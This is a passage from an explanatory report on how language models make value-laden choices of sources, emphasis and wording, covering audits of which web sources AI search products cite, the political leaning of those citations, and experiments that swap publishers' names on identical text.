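# How language models choose sources, emphasis and style, and the values in those choices

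## What makes a choice by a language model value-laden?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text in reply to a request. People use assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look things up, shorten documents and draft letters. In each of these jobs, the model has to decide things the user didn't specify, such as which web pages to rely on, which issue to put first and what style to write in. Often the facts and the request allow more than one answer, and whichever one the model picks gives some things priority over others. Philosophers of science call such choices value-laden, and have argued for decades about similar choices by scientists.

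Suppose a town councillor asks an assistant for a one-page briefing on a proposed 20 mph speed limit. The assistant searches the web and finds the council's own traffic data, a survey by a motoring group and a leaflet from a road-safety charity. All the figures in them are correct, but they will not all fit on one page, so the assistant has to leave some out. It also has to decide whether to open with injuries, journey times or the cost of signs and enforcement, and a councillor who reads only the first paragraph will miss the other two. It has to choose between words such as "accident", which hints at bad luck, and "crash", which leaves open whether somebody was to blame. It could write the briefing as an official memo with numbered paragraphs, or in plain speech that the councillor can read out to residents.

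More research would not settle any of this. The council could establish exactly how many people drivers injured last year and how many seconds the new limit would add to a bus journey, but neither number would show that injuries should come before bus delays. Most people would probably put injuries first, and they would have good reasons, but those reasons concern what matters in a town, which a traffic survey cannot measure. In *An Introduction to Values and Science*, Elliott and Richards describe a similar problem that arises when experts disagree about how likely a nuclear power plant is to malfunction. Whoever presents the experts' conclusions to the public must decide how much completeness to give up to make them easier to read.

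### The definition, and what falls outside it

A choice is value-laden when the facts and the request leave it open and it depends on a judgement of what matters. If the councillor had asked for costs first, the councillor would have decided the order and the assistant would only have had to follow it. If the councillor had asked what the limit on the high street is today, the facts would have determined the answer.

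*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions that call for a normative judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from questions that call for recall, such as one about the current immigration rate. The briefing fits neither category well, because the councillor asked for information and the assistant makes judgements only in carrying out the request. A definition from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suits it better. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts as a value any normative consideration that guides how a model settles on a response, whether or not the model states it. In the paper's example, a user complains of a mismatched role at work. Advice to reshape the role gives weight to personal agency, while advice to treat the mismatch as a chance to learn gives weight to professional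 growth, even if the response uses neither phrase.

Huang and colleagues looked for values in 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. An automated filter classified 44% of them as subjective, meaning that the answer needed significant interpretation and did not rest mainly on facts. That share probably undercounts the conversations that involved value-laden choices, since such a filter could easily classify a briefing full of traffic figures as factual. Among the subjective conversations, clarity appeared as a value in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%, and these two values compete when an answer has to fit on a single page.

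A value-laden choice is different from a factual error, and a briefing with no factual errors can still put one group's concerns first. If the briefing gives 14 injuries where the council recorded 41, anyone with the council's table can correct the number, but the correction doesn't change the order of the issues.

Statistical bias is different from a value-laden choice. An estimate is statistically biased when it repeatedly misses the true number in the same direction, as the council's injury count would if people seldom reported minor injuries. Better data collection reduces this error because there is a true number of injuries, whereas there is no true position for injuries on a page. The two problems sometimes overlap, because an analyst who cannot remove the uncertainty has to decide whether an overestimate or an underestimate would be worse, and Elliott and Richards treat that as a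 question of values too. Researchers who use the statistical term "bias" to describe a model's preference for some publisher need to explain what an even-handed selection would have been, which also requires a judgement.

Finally, a model can state an opinion outright, for instance that the council should adopt the limit. The councillor can see this opinion and argue with it, but preferences expressed through order and wording aren't marked as opinions. Asking the assistant what it prefers doesn't reliably reveal them either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compares which sources twelve models favoured when asked directly with how they chose between texts that had the same meaning but were attributed to different sources. How well the answers matched the choices varied widely. GPT-4.1-Mini, a small OpenAI model, favoured news accounts with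 fewer followers when asked directly, but accounts with more followers when it had to choose.

### Values that nobody intended

The philosopher Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes four things that people mean by the phrase. Values may justify a choice, they may motivate the person who makes it, someone's holding a value may have causally influenced it, or the choice may help or harm something that people value. These distinctions help explain how a choice can be value-laden even when nobody decided on it.

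Only the sense of "value-laden" that concerns motives requires the chooser to have motives. Ward illustrates the causal sense with a family getting a dog. Keira, who wants to save money, lists the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter, and her son Randall picks the cutest of the ten. Keira's thrift shaped Randall's choice although he never thought about money. Ward finds the same pattern in American medical research. In 2015, the National Institutes of Health adopted a policy that encourages researchers to collect and separate their data by sex. A concern for equality motivated the policy and, through it, now shapes the work of scientists who may be unaware of that concern.

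People disagree about whether language models have motives, but the speed-limit example does not depend on the answer. Suppose that the people who rated sample answers during the model's training tended to prefer answers that began with harm to people, though none of them was thinking about speed limits. The model now opens its briefing with injuries, so the raters' priorities have reached the councillor much as Keira's thrift reached Randall. If the briefing then sways the vote, it affects safety, bus times and the council's budget, and it would do so even if the assistant had ordered the paragraphs at random. This last sense is too broad on its own, because a typing error in the injury count could also sway the vote. The definition therefore also requires that the facts leave the choice open.

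### Where a priority can enter

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a person or procedure can slant the briefing at each one. *Value Drifts* and other experiments have shown this happening at particular stages, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The process begins with the selection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. In pre-training, the long first round of learning, the model works through this collection and adjusts its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. It learns both facts and habits this way. If the collection relies heavily on newspapers that wrote "accident", the model becomes more likely to use that word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus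 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the method of selection greatly affects a system's abilities and tendencies.

After pre-training, a model can continue text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers then post-train it to do what users ask, first by showing it examples of requests with suitable replies and then by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues tracked how post-training changes a model's stances. They started with a small base model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, and trained one copy on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and another on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises. At intervals, they asked each copy about immigration and other contested topics and had another model, GPT-4o, classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

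Training on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Alpaca was meant to teach a model to follow instructions in general, yet it also shifted the model's answers on immigration. This is a clear demonstration of an unintended value, though the largest models in the experiment had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and companies publish little about how they train their leading products. Khan and colleagues noticed something similar with publishers. Two models built from the same base model with different post-training had markedly different preferences among sources.

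Deliberate instructions also shape these choices. A developer can write rules for how its model should behave, and a company that builds a product on the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. A firm that sells software to councils might tell the model to use plain English and rely on official statistics. That instruction would exclude the motoring group and the charity from the briefing before the councillor typed anything, and the councillor might never learn why.

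If the assistant can search the web, the search adds another filter. The search engine returns a limited list of pages, ranked by its own criteria, and the model reads some of these and uses fewer. It can't use the charity's leaflet if the leaflet isn't in the results. If the councillor pastes the documents into the conversation instead, the search filter is gone, but the model still has to choose the order and wording of its answer.

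Finally, the request itself affects the model's choices. "A briefing for the road-safety committee" calls for a different opening than "a briefing for shopkeepers". When the user gives no instruction on a point, the model uses a default. The councillor specified only a subject and a length, which leaves nearly everything to defaults.

Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values enter machine learning through the design of the learning program, as well as through the data and the use of the results. In practice these stages overlap, and someone who sees only the finished page usually cannot tell which stage led the model to put injuries first, for example, though people often blame the training text for whatever they dislike.

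### A preference in one task may not hold in another

A model's priorities vary with context, so an auditor can't measure them just once. Some of this variation is plainly sensible, since a good librarian would also favor different journals for different subjects. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers on offer were about health, and 19% of the time when they were about computer vision.

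In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put some 8,000 questions to a set of large models that are now old. The models' answers stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded a question, translated it, or switched from multiple choice to free text, but they were less stable on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones.

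Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the model's task. They put more than 1.2 million forced choices between two options to five models, from a small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to their project page, the news prompt begins with "You are writing a news article" and ends by telling the model to write the article and state which option it prefers. Other versions ask for a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and a neutral version asks only for a comparison and a verdict. No version told the model to play a different person, which researchers already knew would shift its answers.

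Trhlik and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of 15 countries on six traits, including better "vibes", more beautiful people and longer life expectancy. For each model and trait, they compared every pair of writing tasks, and the pattern of winning countries differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 5%. To test whether any small change would have the same effect, they ran checks on the larger Llama model. Changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30 and changing the amount of randomness in the model's word choice did so in 8 of 150. Results differed between tasks more often on questions of taste (40%) than on questions of fact (31%). The differences on taste are the ones that bear on values, because life expectancy has a right answer, and a model that names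 a different winner in two tasks has made a factual error in one of them.

The other experiment used 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a particular region, receiving a sum of money, saving 100 dogs or stopping the model's own shutdown. The researchers calculated a score for each outcome from its wins and losses, with "no change" fixed at zero. The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Dividing one score by another gives an exchange rate, such as how much money counts for as much as one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Some pairs varied far more, but a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero, so the median is more reliable.

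The neutral version is also a context, so an auditor who uses it to find a model's real preferences only measures how the model behaves in that context. The neutral version drew formal, essay-like reasoning with more hedging than any other task, and in it all five models leaned further towards Global North countries than they did on average.

None of this research directly tested sources, emphasis or wording, and forced choices may exaggerate the differences. When Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely on 100 topics and scored the texts for emotion and personality, the models' rankings changed between tasks, but the typical difference was only 0.3 percentage points. They also could not tell whether a task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. Either way, an assistant's answer about whether it trusts the motoring group or the charity is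 weak evidence of which one it will rely on in a council briefing, and its choice there is weak evidence of what it will do in a post for the residents' Facebook page.

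## Which web sources do AI answers cite?

When an AI assistant searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it finds, it usually links to some of them. Researchers call this generative search. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot all do it, and so do the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary results. Outsiders can't see how these products choose their sources, but they can count the links, and several research teams have done so since 2025. A few sites get a large share of the links, and which sites get the most varies between companies' products. Among news outlets, those whose links American Democrats share are cited far more often than those whose links Republicans share. The reasons for these patterns are harder to establish, because a page has to get through several stages before a link to it appears.

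### From question to citation

If the councillor from the speed-limit example asks for the briefing again, the product's first step is to determine whether to search the web. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared search logs with the links in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. All the models were in search mode, but the logs listed no page visits for 34% of the answers from Google's Gemini models and 24% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Either the models wrote those answers from what they had learned in training, or the companies left the visits out of the logs.

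If the product searches, it can rewrite the request as one or more search queries. For the briefing, it might search for "casualties in 20 mph zones" and never for "bus delays in 20 mph zones", so most of the pages it gets back will be about injuries. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined the queries that ChatGPT issued for 80 real requests. Eighteen of the 23 commercial requests led to a search, compared with 2 of the 55 informational ones, and requests that triggered a search produced 2.1 queries on average. The sample is small and comes from a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, and the behaviour may change quickly. In July 2026 tests reported in *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026), ChatGPT searched in most runs when given questions that call for a list of items.

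A search engine then returns a limited set of pages. The council's traffic table won't be among them if the engine has never indexed it, or if the council's website blocks the company's crawler, the program that collects pages. The product may re-rank the pages and trim them to fit what the model can process at once. The model writes its answer from the remaining text, and the product attaches source links to particular statements.

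Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, writes the chance of a citation as a product of two probabilities:

P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited | exposed)

A page counts as exposed when it reaches the process that writes the answer and its citations. Suppose the charity's leaflet reaches the model in half of all runs, and the model cites it in 40% of those. The leaflet is then cited in 20% of answers. The result would be the same if the leaflet reached the model in every run and the model cited it 20% of the time. Counting citations therefore can't show how often the search missed the leaflet and how often the model received it but didn't cite it.

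AI answers also don't link to every page that the product read. Strauss and colleagues subtracted the number of sites each answer cited from the number in its log. At the median, Perplexity's Sonar models visited ten sites and cited five, while Gemini visited four and cited none. GPT-4o visited two and cited two, but its log may be incomplete, since 7% of its citations pointed to pages missing from it. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trims the log to roughly what the answer cites. On identical questions, each additional site visited added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the model. The researchers counted every page in a log as relevant, so part of the gap between visits and citations may be pages that the model read and had good reason not to cite.

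Those models are old now, and the way models cite sources has changed. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected 2,848 answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 91% of the answers had citations, and Gemini's answers had seven on average.

### A few sites collect a large share of the links

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025. They come from *Search Arena* (2025), a project in which people put a question to two search-enabled models and could vote for the better answer. The answers contained 366,087 links to 83,533 sites. Yang matched the sites against a list of news outlets and found that 9% of the links went to news and 10% to social media.

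The news links go mostly to a few outlets. Yang measured this concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The index is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of links and approaches 1 when one outlet gets nearly all of them. If one of ten outlets gets 91 links and the other nine get one each, the index is 0.81. The index for OpenAI's models was slightly higher.

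| News citations, spring 2025 (Yang) | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited outlet | Reuters, 22.8% | Indiatimes, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Perplexity's inequality index is higher than Google's even though its top 20 outlets have a smaller share of citations. Perplexity cited many outlets only once or twice, which raises the inequality among all the outlets it cited. A publisher outside the top 20 might still prefer Perplexity because it occasionally cites such outlets, so the index alone is a poor guide to how open a product is to small outlets.

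Models from the same company cited similar news outlets, but the outlets differed considerably between the three companies. ChatGPT's users saw many citations to Reuters and the Associated Press, while Perplexity's users saw citations spread across more outlets.

Allaham and Diakopoulos studied citations to all kinds of sites, not only news. Their 712 questions covered politics, health and the environment, and excluded questions specific to countries other than the United States. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations, while 59% of sites were cited only once. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.65, and Copilot's the least, at 0.49. Government sites received a third of the citations within the top 25, but roughly two fifths of those went to PubMed Central, a US government archive that mostly holds journal articles by researchers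 outside the government. News outlets barely appeared in the top 25.

They also ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. In a preliminary test, Pangram had correctly identified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI-generated texts. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-generated material. If all of those articles were AI-generated, 16% is probably too low. Pangram cannot judge whether a page is accurate or well written.

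About 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. A product that cited only those 25 would avoid nearly all of them, but it would also exclude every small charity and local paper. A developer has to decide how much machine-written material to accept in order to include small publishers, and can't work that out from the detector's percentages.

### Different products cite different pages

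*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources given by ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 11,500 queries run in December 2025. It used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of links two lists share by the number of different links across both. Two lists of nine links with three in common contain 15 different links, so their index is 3/15, or 0.2.

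The average index was below that for every pair: 0.18 between Search and AI Overviews, 0.16 between Search and Gemini, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine links, so a typical pair shared two or three. The two AI products had the least in common, although Google makes all three products and AI Overviews run on a light version of Gemini. Ordinary search engines also overlap little with each other. On a sample of 100 queries, and with a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, ordinary Google results had less in common with Bing's than they had with either AI product's in the main comparison.

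AI Overviews and Gemini were also less likely than Search to cite government and educational institutions, and more likely to cite pages that Google owns, such as YouTube. This is compatible with the large government share that Allaham and Diakopoulos found, because Grossman and colleagues compared the AI products with ordinary search, which cites government sites even more. The first link in Search led to one of the world's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini.

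Popularity is a rough measure of reliability, and a specialist site can have better information on speed limits than a national newspaper. But a councillor can quickly judge a familiar source, and has to research an unfamiliar one or trust it without checking.

For political queries, Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of these questions. AI Overviews and Gemini both cited government pages, such as the official site of Congress, less often than Search did. AI Overviews cited the *New York Times*, Politico and the Associated Press more often, while Gemini more often cited Fandom, a host of fan-written encyclopedias, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, gives medium or low credibility to 10.6%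 of the rated sources in Search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. It rates only about half of the sources, and the difference between Search and AI Overviews is too small to conclude much from.

A single unreliable source can make an AI answer wrong. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

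The same product can also cite different pages when somebody asks the same thing twice. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice and compared the sources, finding an average Jaccard index of 0.78 for Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Trivial edits, such as writing "what's" for "what is", changed the sources of AI Overviews further. Tannenbaum compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on 15 commercial prompts and found much less agreement. Two products had no link in common in 85% of the comparisons, and within one product about two thirds of the links changed from one day to the next. These figures probably exaggerate how unstable citations are in general, because all 15 prompts were about software for tracking visibility in AI search, a field with many interchangeable marketing pages.

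Busch-Geertsema and colleagues ran the largest test of repeated prompts. They sent each of 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, and collected 60,000 answers. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. The average overlap in source sites between two runs was 0.54 for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.85 for Perplexity, which usually repeated the same search query.

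Differences in cited sources explained little of the variation in answers. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same query scored 0.82 on average when they cited the same sites and 0.77 when they cited different ones. So a publisher whose site gets cited hasn't necessarily changed what the answer recommends. An auditor who asks a question once sees only one of a wide range of possible answers, although averaging over thousands of questions evens out much of this variation.

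### The political leaning of cited news

Yang scored each outlet's political leaning using a dataset that matches more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their voter registration records. An outlet scores close to −1 if the people who share its links are overwhelmingly Democrats, and close to +1 if they are overwhelmingly Republicans. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and outlets above 0.33 as right-leaning.

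On this scale, Google's models gave 26.3% of their news citations to left-leaning outlets and 0.8% to right-leaning ones. The figures were 23.6% and 1.2% for Perplexity, and 14.5% and 0.3% for OpenAI. Every company's models cited centrist outlets most of the time. OpenAI's models cited left-leaning outlets least, but they had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning citations, about 48 to 1. OpenAI would therefore rank last for someone who wants readers to encounter conservative outlets, but first for someone who wants them to read mostly centrist ones.

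Among the 1,534 *Search Arena* comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, Yang found no significant link between the votes and the political leaning or quality of the outlets. Longer answers did win more often. The data included so few right-leaning citations that users rarely had a chance to vote for or against answers that cited them, so this is weak evidence that people are indifferent. It does suggest that a company that tuned its product on such votes would face little pressure to change the mix of outlets it cites.

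The pattern may have persisted into the autumn of 2026, though the evidence covers only five questions, far too few for an estimate. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an experiment on auditing AI agents, required politically balanced sets of search results for five questions about the US midterm elections. It drew them from articles that live systems cited on 1 and 20 September. For three of the questions, those articles included too few right-leaning ones, and more had to be found through a separate search.

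### What could explain the skew

Part of the skew may come from the measure. The score depends on which Americans share an outlet, and it assigns an American leaning even to foreign outlets. El País, Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC all count as left-leaning, and together they make up more than a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning citations. The score also rates whole outlets rather than individual articles, so a football report in a left-leaning paper counts the same as an editorial. But the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* all fall in the centre, and a scale that moved them to the left would make the skew larger. The choice of measure therefore changes the size of the skew but doesn't remove it. Without the three foreign outlets, more than 10% of the citations from OpenAI's models would still be left-leaning, against 0.3% right-leaning.

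Another possibility is that the products pick better outlets, and that well-rated outlets tend to have Democratic readers. About 90% to 96% of the news citations, depending on the company, did go to outlets in the upper half of a quality scale that combines ratings from fact-checkers, researchers and rating firms. But Yang analysed leaning and quality separately, so we don't know whether the products would still favour the left among outlets with the same rating. The ratings also rest on judgements about what good journalism is, which people on the right and left may dispute.

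The skew may also start with the supply of pages or with the search engine. Yang cites earlier audits that found a left lean in ordinary Google results. In one study Yang summarises, Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o, and the AI tool's sources leaned left slightly less than Google's. If that holds generally, much of the skew in AI search comes from the search results or the pages available. The comparison doesn't show whether the web has more left-leaning pages on most subjects or search engines rank them higher. Yang also checked whether users' questions were responsible, and a left tilt remained after adjusting for topic, purpose and country. But most of the questions weren't political, so they are weak evidence about answers on subjects like immigration or tax.

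Crawler blocks change which outlets are available. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Yang found few low-quality outlets among the citations, even though this difference should push AI answers towards worse sources, so something else in the process must be limiting their use.

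Blocks do seem to affect which sites individual products cite. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including Reuters, the BBC, CNN and the *New York Times*. All of them used a Google crawler setting to block Gemini from using their pages. Google says this setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, but AI Overviews also cited sites that used it less often than Search did, which Grossman and colleagues could not explain.

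Seven of those 21 publishers, all scored as centrist, were among Perplexity's 20 most-cited news outlets in Yang's data, but none was among Google's. Without them, Google's models have to rely more on other outlets, and several that they cite often, such as Al Jazeera, PBS and *The Hindu*, score as left-leaning. Blocking could help explain why Google had the highest left-leaning share, even though no publisher intended that. The list of blocked publishers dates from months after Yang's data, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. It also doesn't explain why right-leaning outlets were so rare everywhere.

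Before the spring of 2025, OpenAI had announced licensing deals with five of the eight news outlets that its models cited most: the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time* and *The Atlantic*. A deal may give the models access to paywalled articles, which would help to explain how the *Financial Times*, a subscription paper, came third. But the Associated Press would probably rank high without a deal, because so many other outlets rely on its reporting. Comparing each publisher's citations before and after it signed would provide much better evidence, but neither Yang nor Strauss and colleagues did this. Only *The Atlantic* among these five scores as left-leaning, so the deals would explain the concentration of citations better than their political skew.

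The skew isn't universal. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a public information service in Iceland before the country's referendum on resuming membership talks with the European Union, in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. The service used Gemini and open web search to answer 287 questions. The researchers used a national survey to score each Icelandic news outlet, taking the share of its audience that was right-wing and subtracting the share that was left-wing. The cited outlets were 0.17 to the right of the population. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the most widely used news source in Iceland.

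The quality of the sources can't explain that result. Specialist reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-based answers they checked, and the outlets that drew the most objections tended to have right-leaning, nationalist audiences. The service was instructed to prefer reputable sources and avoid partisan ones.

Einarsson and colleagues ran the same questions through the same model a few days later, with nearly the same instructions. The rightward lean vanished, and RÚV received 50 citations. Apart from the date, the only difference they could identify was that the rerun collected the links in a structured format, while the live service took them from the reference lists the model wrote at the end of its answers. The first result rests on only 153 citations, but a political lean that disappears after such a change is hard to attribute to political values in the model. Some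 influence from the model is equally hard to rule out, because all these audits observe the search engine and the model working together. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to give the model the same text under different publishers' names.

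## Does the model itself trust some publishers more than others?

Citation counts can't show whether a model trusts Reuters more than Fox News, because they also depend on the search tool. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) notes that Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's own index, while OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google for ChatGPT. State media are also free to read, unlike many prominent Western outlets, so a model that cites a state broadcaster may not have had access to a better source.

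Experiments that switch the publishers' names on the same text avoid this problem. They show that most models favour some names over others and larger models tend to do so more strongly. Telling a model to disregard the name has had little effect. Whether favouring a name is a fault depends on whether the name carries information that the text lacks.

### Same text, different names

Khan and colleagues say a model has a latent source preference if it favours content under one publisher's name over the same content under another's. They tested twelve models from six providers for such preferences among news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops.

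For the news test, the researchers had ChatGPT write pairs of one-paragraph articles on the same topic, such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. They told each model that it was an experienced news editor, showed it both articles, each labeled with an outlet's name, and asked which one better met journalistic standards. In the journal test, the model chose between two paraphrases of a paper's title and abstract for a university reading list. In the shopping test, the product, price and description were the same and only the shop differed.

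The researchers compared every source with every other and controlled for order, since models often lean towards whichever option comes first. They then calculated a preference percentage for each source s:

P(s) = comparisons that s won / comparisons that s took part in

Suppose the council's name wins 60 of 100 comparisons with the road-safety charity and 90 of 100 with the motoring group. The council's preference percentage is then 150/200, or 75%. If names had no effect on the model's choices, every source would score 50%.

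The standard deviation of these percentages measures how strong a model's preferences are. It is 0 if every source wins half its comparisons. With this many sources, it is about 29 if each source always beats every source ranked below it. The table gives the figure for five of the models. The first column is for a test in which the researchers asked the model which of two outlets had higher standards, without showing it any articles.

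| Spread of preference percentages | News outlets, asked outright | News outlets, choosing articles | Journals, choosing papers | Shops, choosing products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini (size unpublished) | 29.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 (15 billion parameters) | 29.2 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 28.4 | 19.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama (8 billion) | 21.3 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
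| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 6.7 | 10.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models generally had stronger preferences, with exceptions such as Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model, which had weaker preferences among news outlets than the company's 8-billion-parameter model. A model can score 0 without being fair. For example, a model that always picked the first product would score 0, because each shop comes first equally often.

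Models with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources to favour. Khan and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same web text. So if one company's assistant passes over a publisher, a competitor's assistant may do the same.

The preferences also depended on the subject, mostly in a sensible way. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won far more often for health papers than for computer vision papers. Best Buy, an electronics chain, did best in electronics, winning 97% of the time, compared with 51% for groceries. Some results are harder to defend. For example, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation for papers in computational linguistics. Subject made less difference for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

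A model can only favour a publisher it recognises. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown its name, but only 53% of the time when shown its X handle, which is close to the rate expected for an unknown source. Khan and colleagues worry more about the reverse error, in which a model could trust a fake source because somebody invented a handle or web address that resembles a trusted name.

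### Real news stories with the labels switched

In practice, outlets publish different stories, so a model has to weigh the outlet's name against the article's content. Khan and colleagues tested this with 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about each event. The model saw all three articles and picked one to publish. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version and showed them in another. In further versions they switched the names, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name and vice versa.

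Showing the publishers' names changed the choices substantially. When the labels were switched, most of the larger models still chose left-leaning and centrist names, even on articles from right-leaning outlets. The right-leaning articles were at some disadvantage because of their content, and their publishers' names added to it. Smaller models from the same companies spread their choices more evenly. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that an article's source affects whether models cite it more than its content does.

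So the model itself can add to the leftward skew that audits find in the citations of AI search products. The experiment doesn't show how much it adds, because live products use different models and a search engine has already filtered the pages. The wording of the task may also have strengthened the effect, because an outlet's reputation is relevant to "journalistic standards". Reputation might matter less if the councillor asked which article best explains the speed limit.

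### Instructions that fail and instructions that work

In another version of the AllSides test, the prompt told the model to ignore any preconceptions about news sources and focus on the article's quality. The instruction had little effect, and for some models it even increased the share of left-leaning and centrist choices.

A second case study had a different outcome. Khan and colleagues had models choose a seller for a client, using 59,375 product records from Amazon's French, German and American sites, each with offers from competing sellers. Without further guidance, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time. Instructing it to choose on price raised that to 70%, and instructing it to choose on delivery speed raised its choice of the fastest offer from 53.9% to 69.3%.

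This is probably because an instruction to choose on price directs the model to a number in every offer, while an instruction to ignore names provides nothing comparable. The model still has to decide which article is better, and if the name has already influenced that judgement, it has no independent measure to correct it with. The Amazon sellers were also mostly little-known companies, so there was probably less of a preference to overcome. Even then, the model chose a more expensive offer in 30% of cases.

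Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this difference more directly in *Source Preference in the Wild* by having five models choose between two products that met the same requirements, one from a shop the model favoured and one from a shop it avoided. The models chose the favoured shop's product 69% to 96% of the time. Some justified this by reasoning that the shop usually had low prices, although the listing gave no price.

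The researchers then tried two instructions. A general one, that the shop had nothing to do with the price, changed the results by at most 1.3 percentage points. A specific one, that the other shop was usually cheap, lowered the favoured shop's share by 7 to 23 points. The specific instruction works by replacing one assumption with another that may be false, and whoever writes it must know which shop the model avoids.

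Software may find better wordings than anyone would think of unaided. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automatic search for prompts, and the prompts it found reduced the influence of outlets' names. For a firm that sells software to councils, though, "use official casualty statistics" is probably a more dependable instruction than "don't favour any source".

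### Larger and newer models

Khan and colleagues tested small models. The largest with a published size has 14.7 billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI are the "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-4.1. Two later experiments extend the evidence to larger and newer models, though neither uses real news outlets.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset, and gave each model two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as where a company had its headquarters. They made up the sources themselves, so that a model couldn't draw on what it had learned about a particular newspaper. First they recorded the probability that the model would choose answer A with no sources shown, and then the probability with a source on each table. The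 difference is the source preference:

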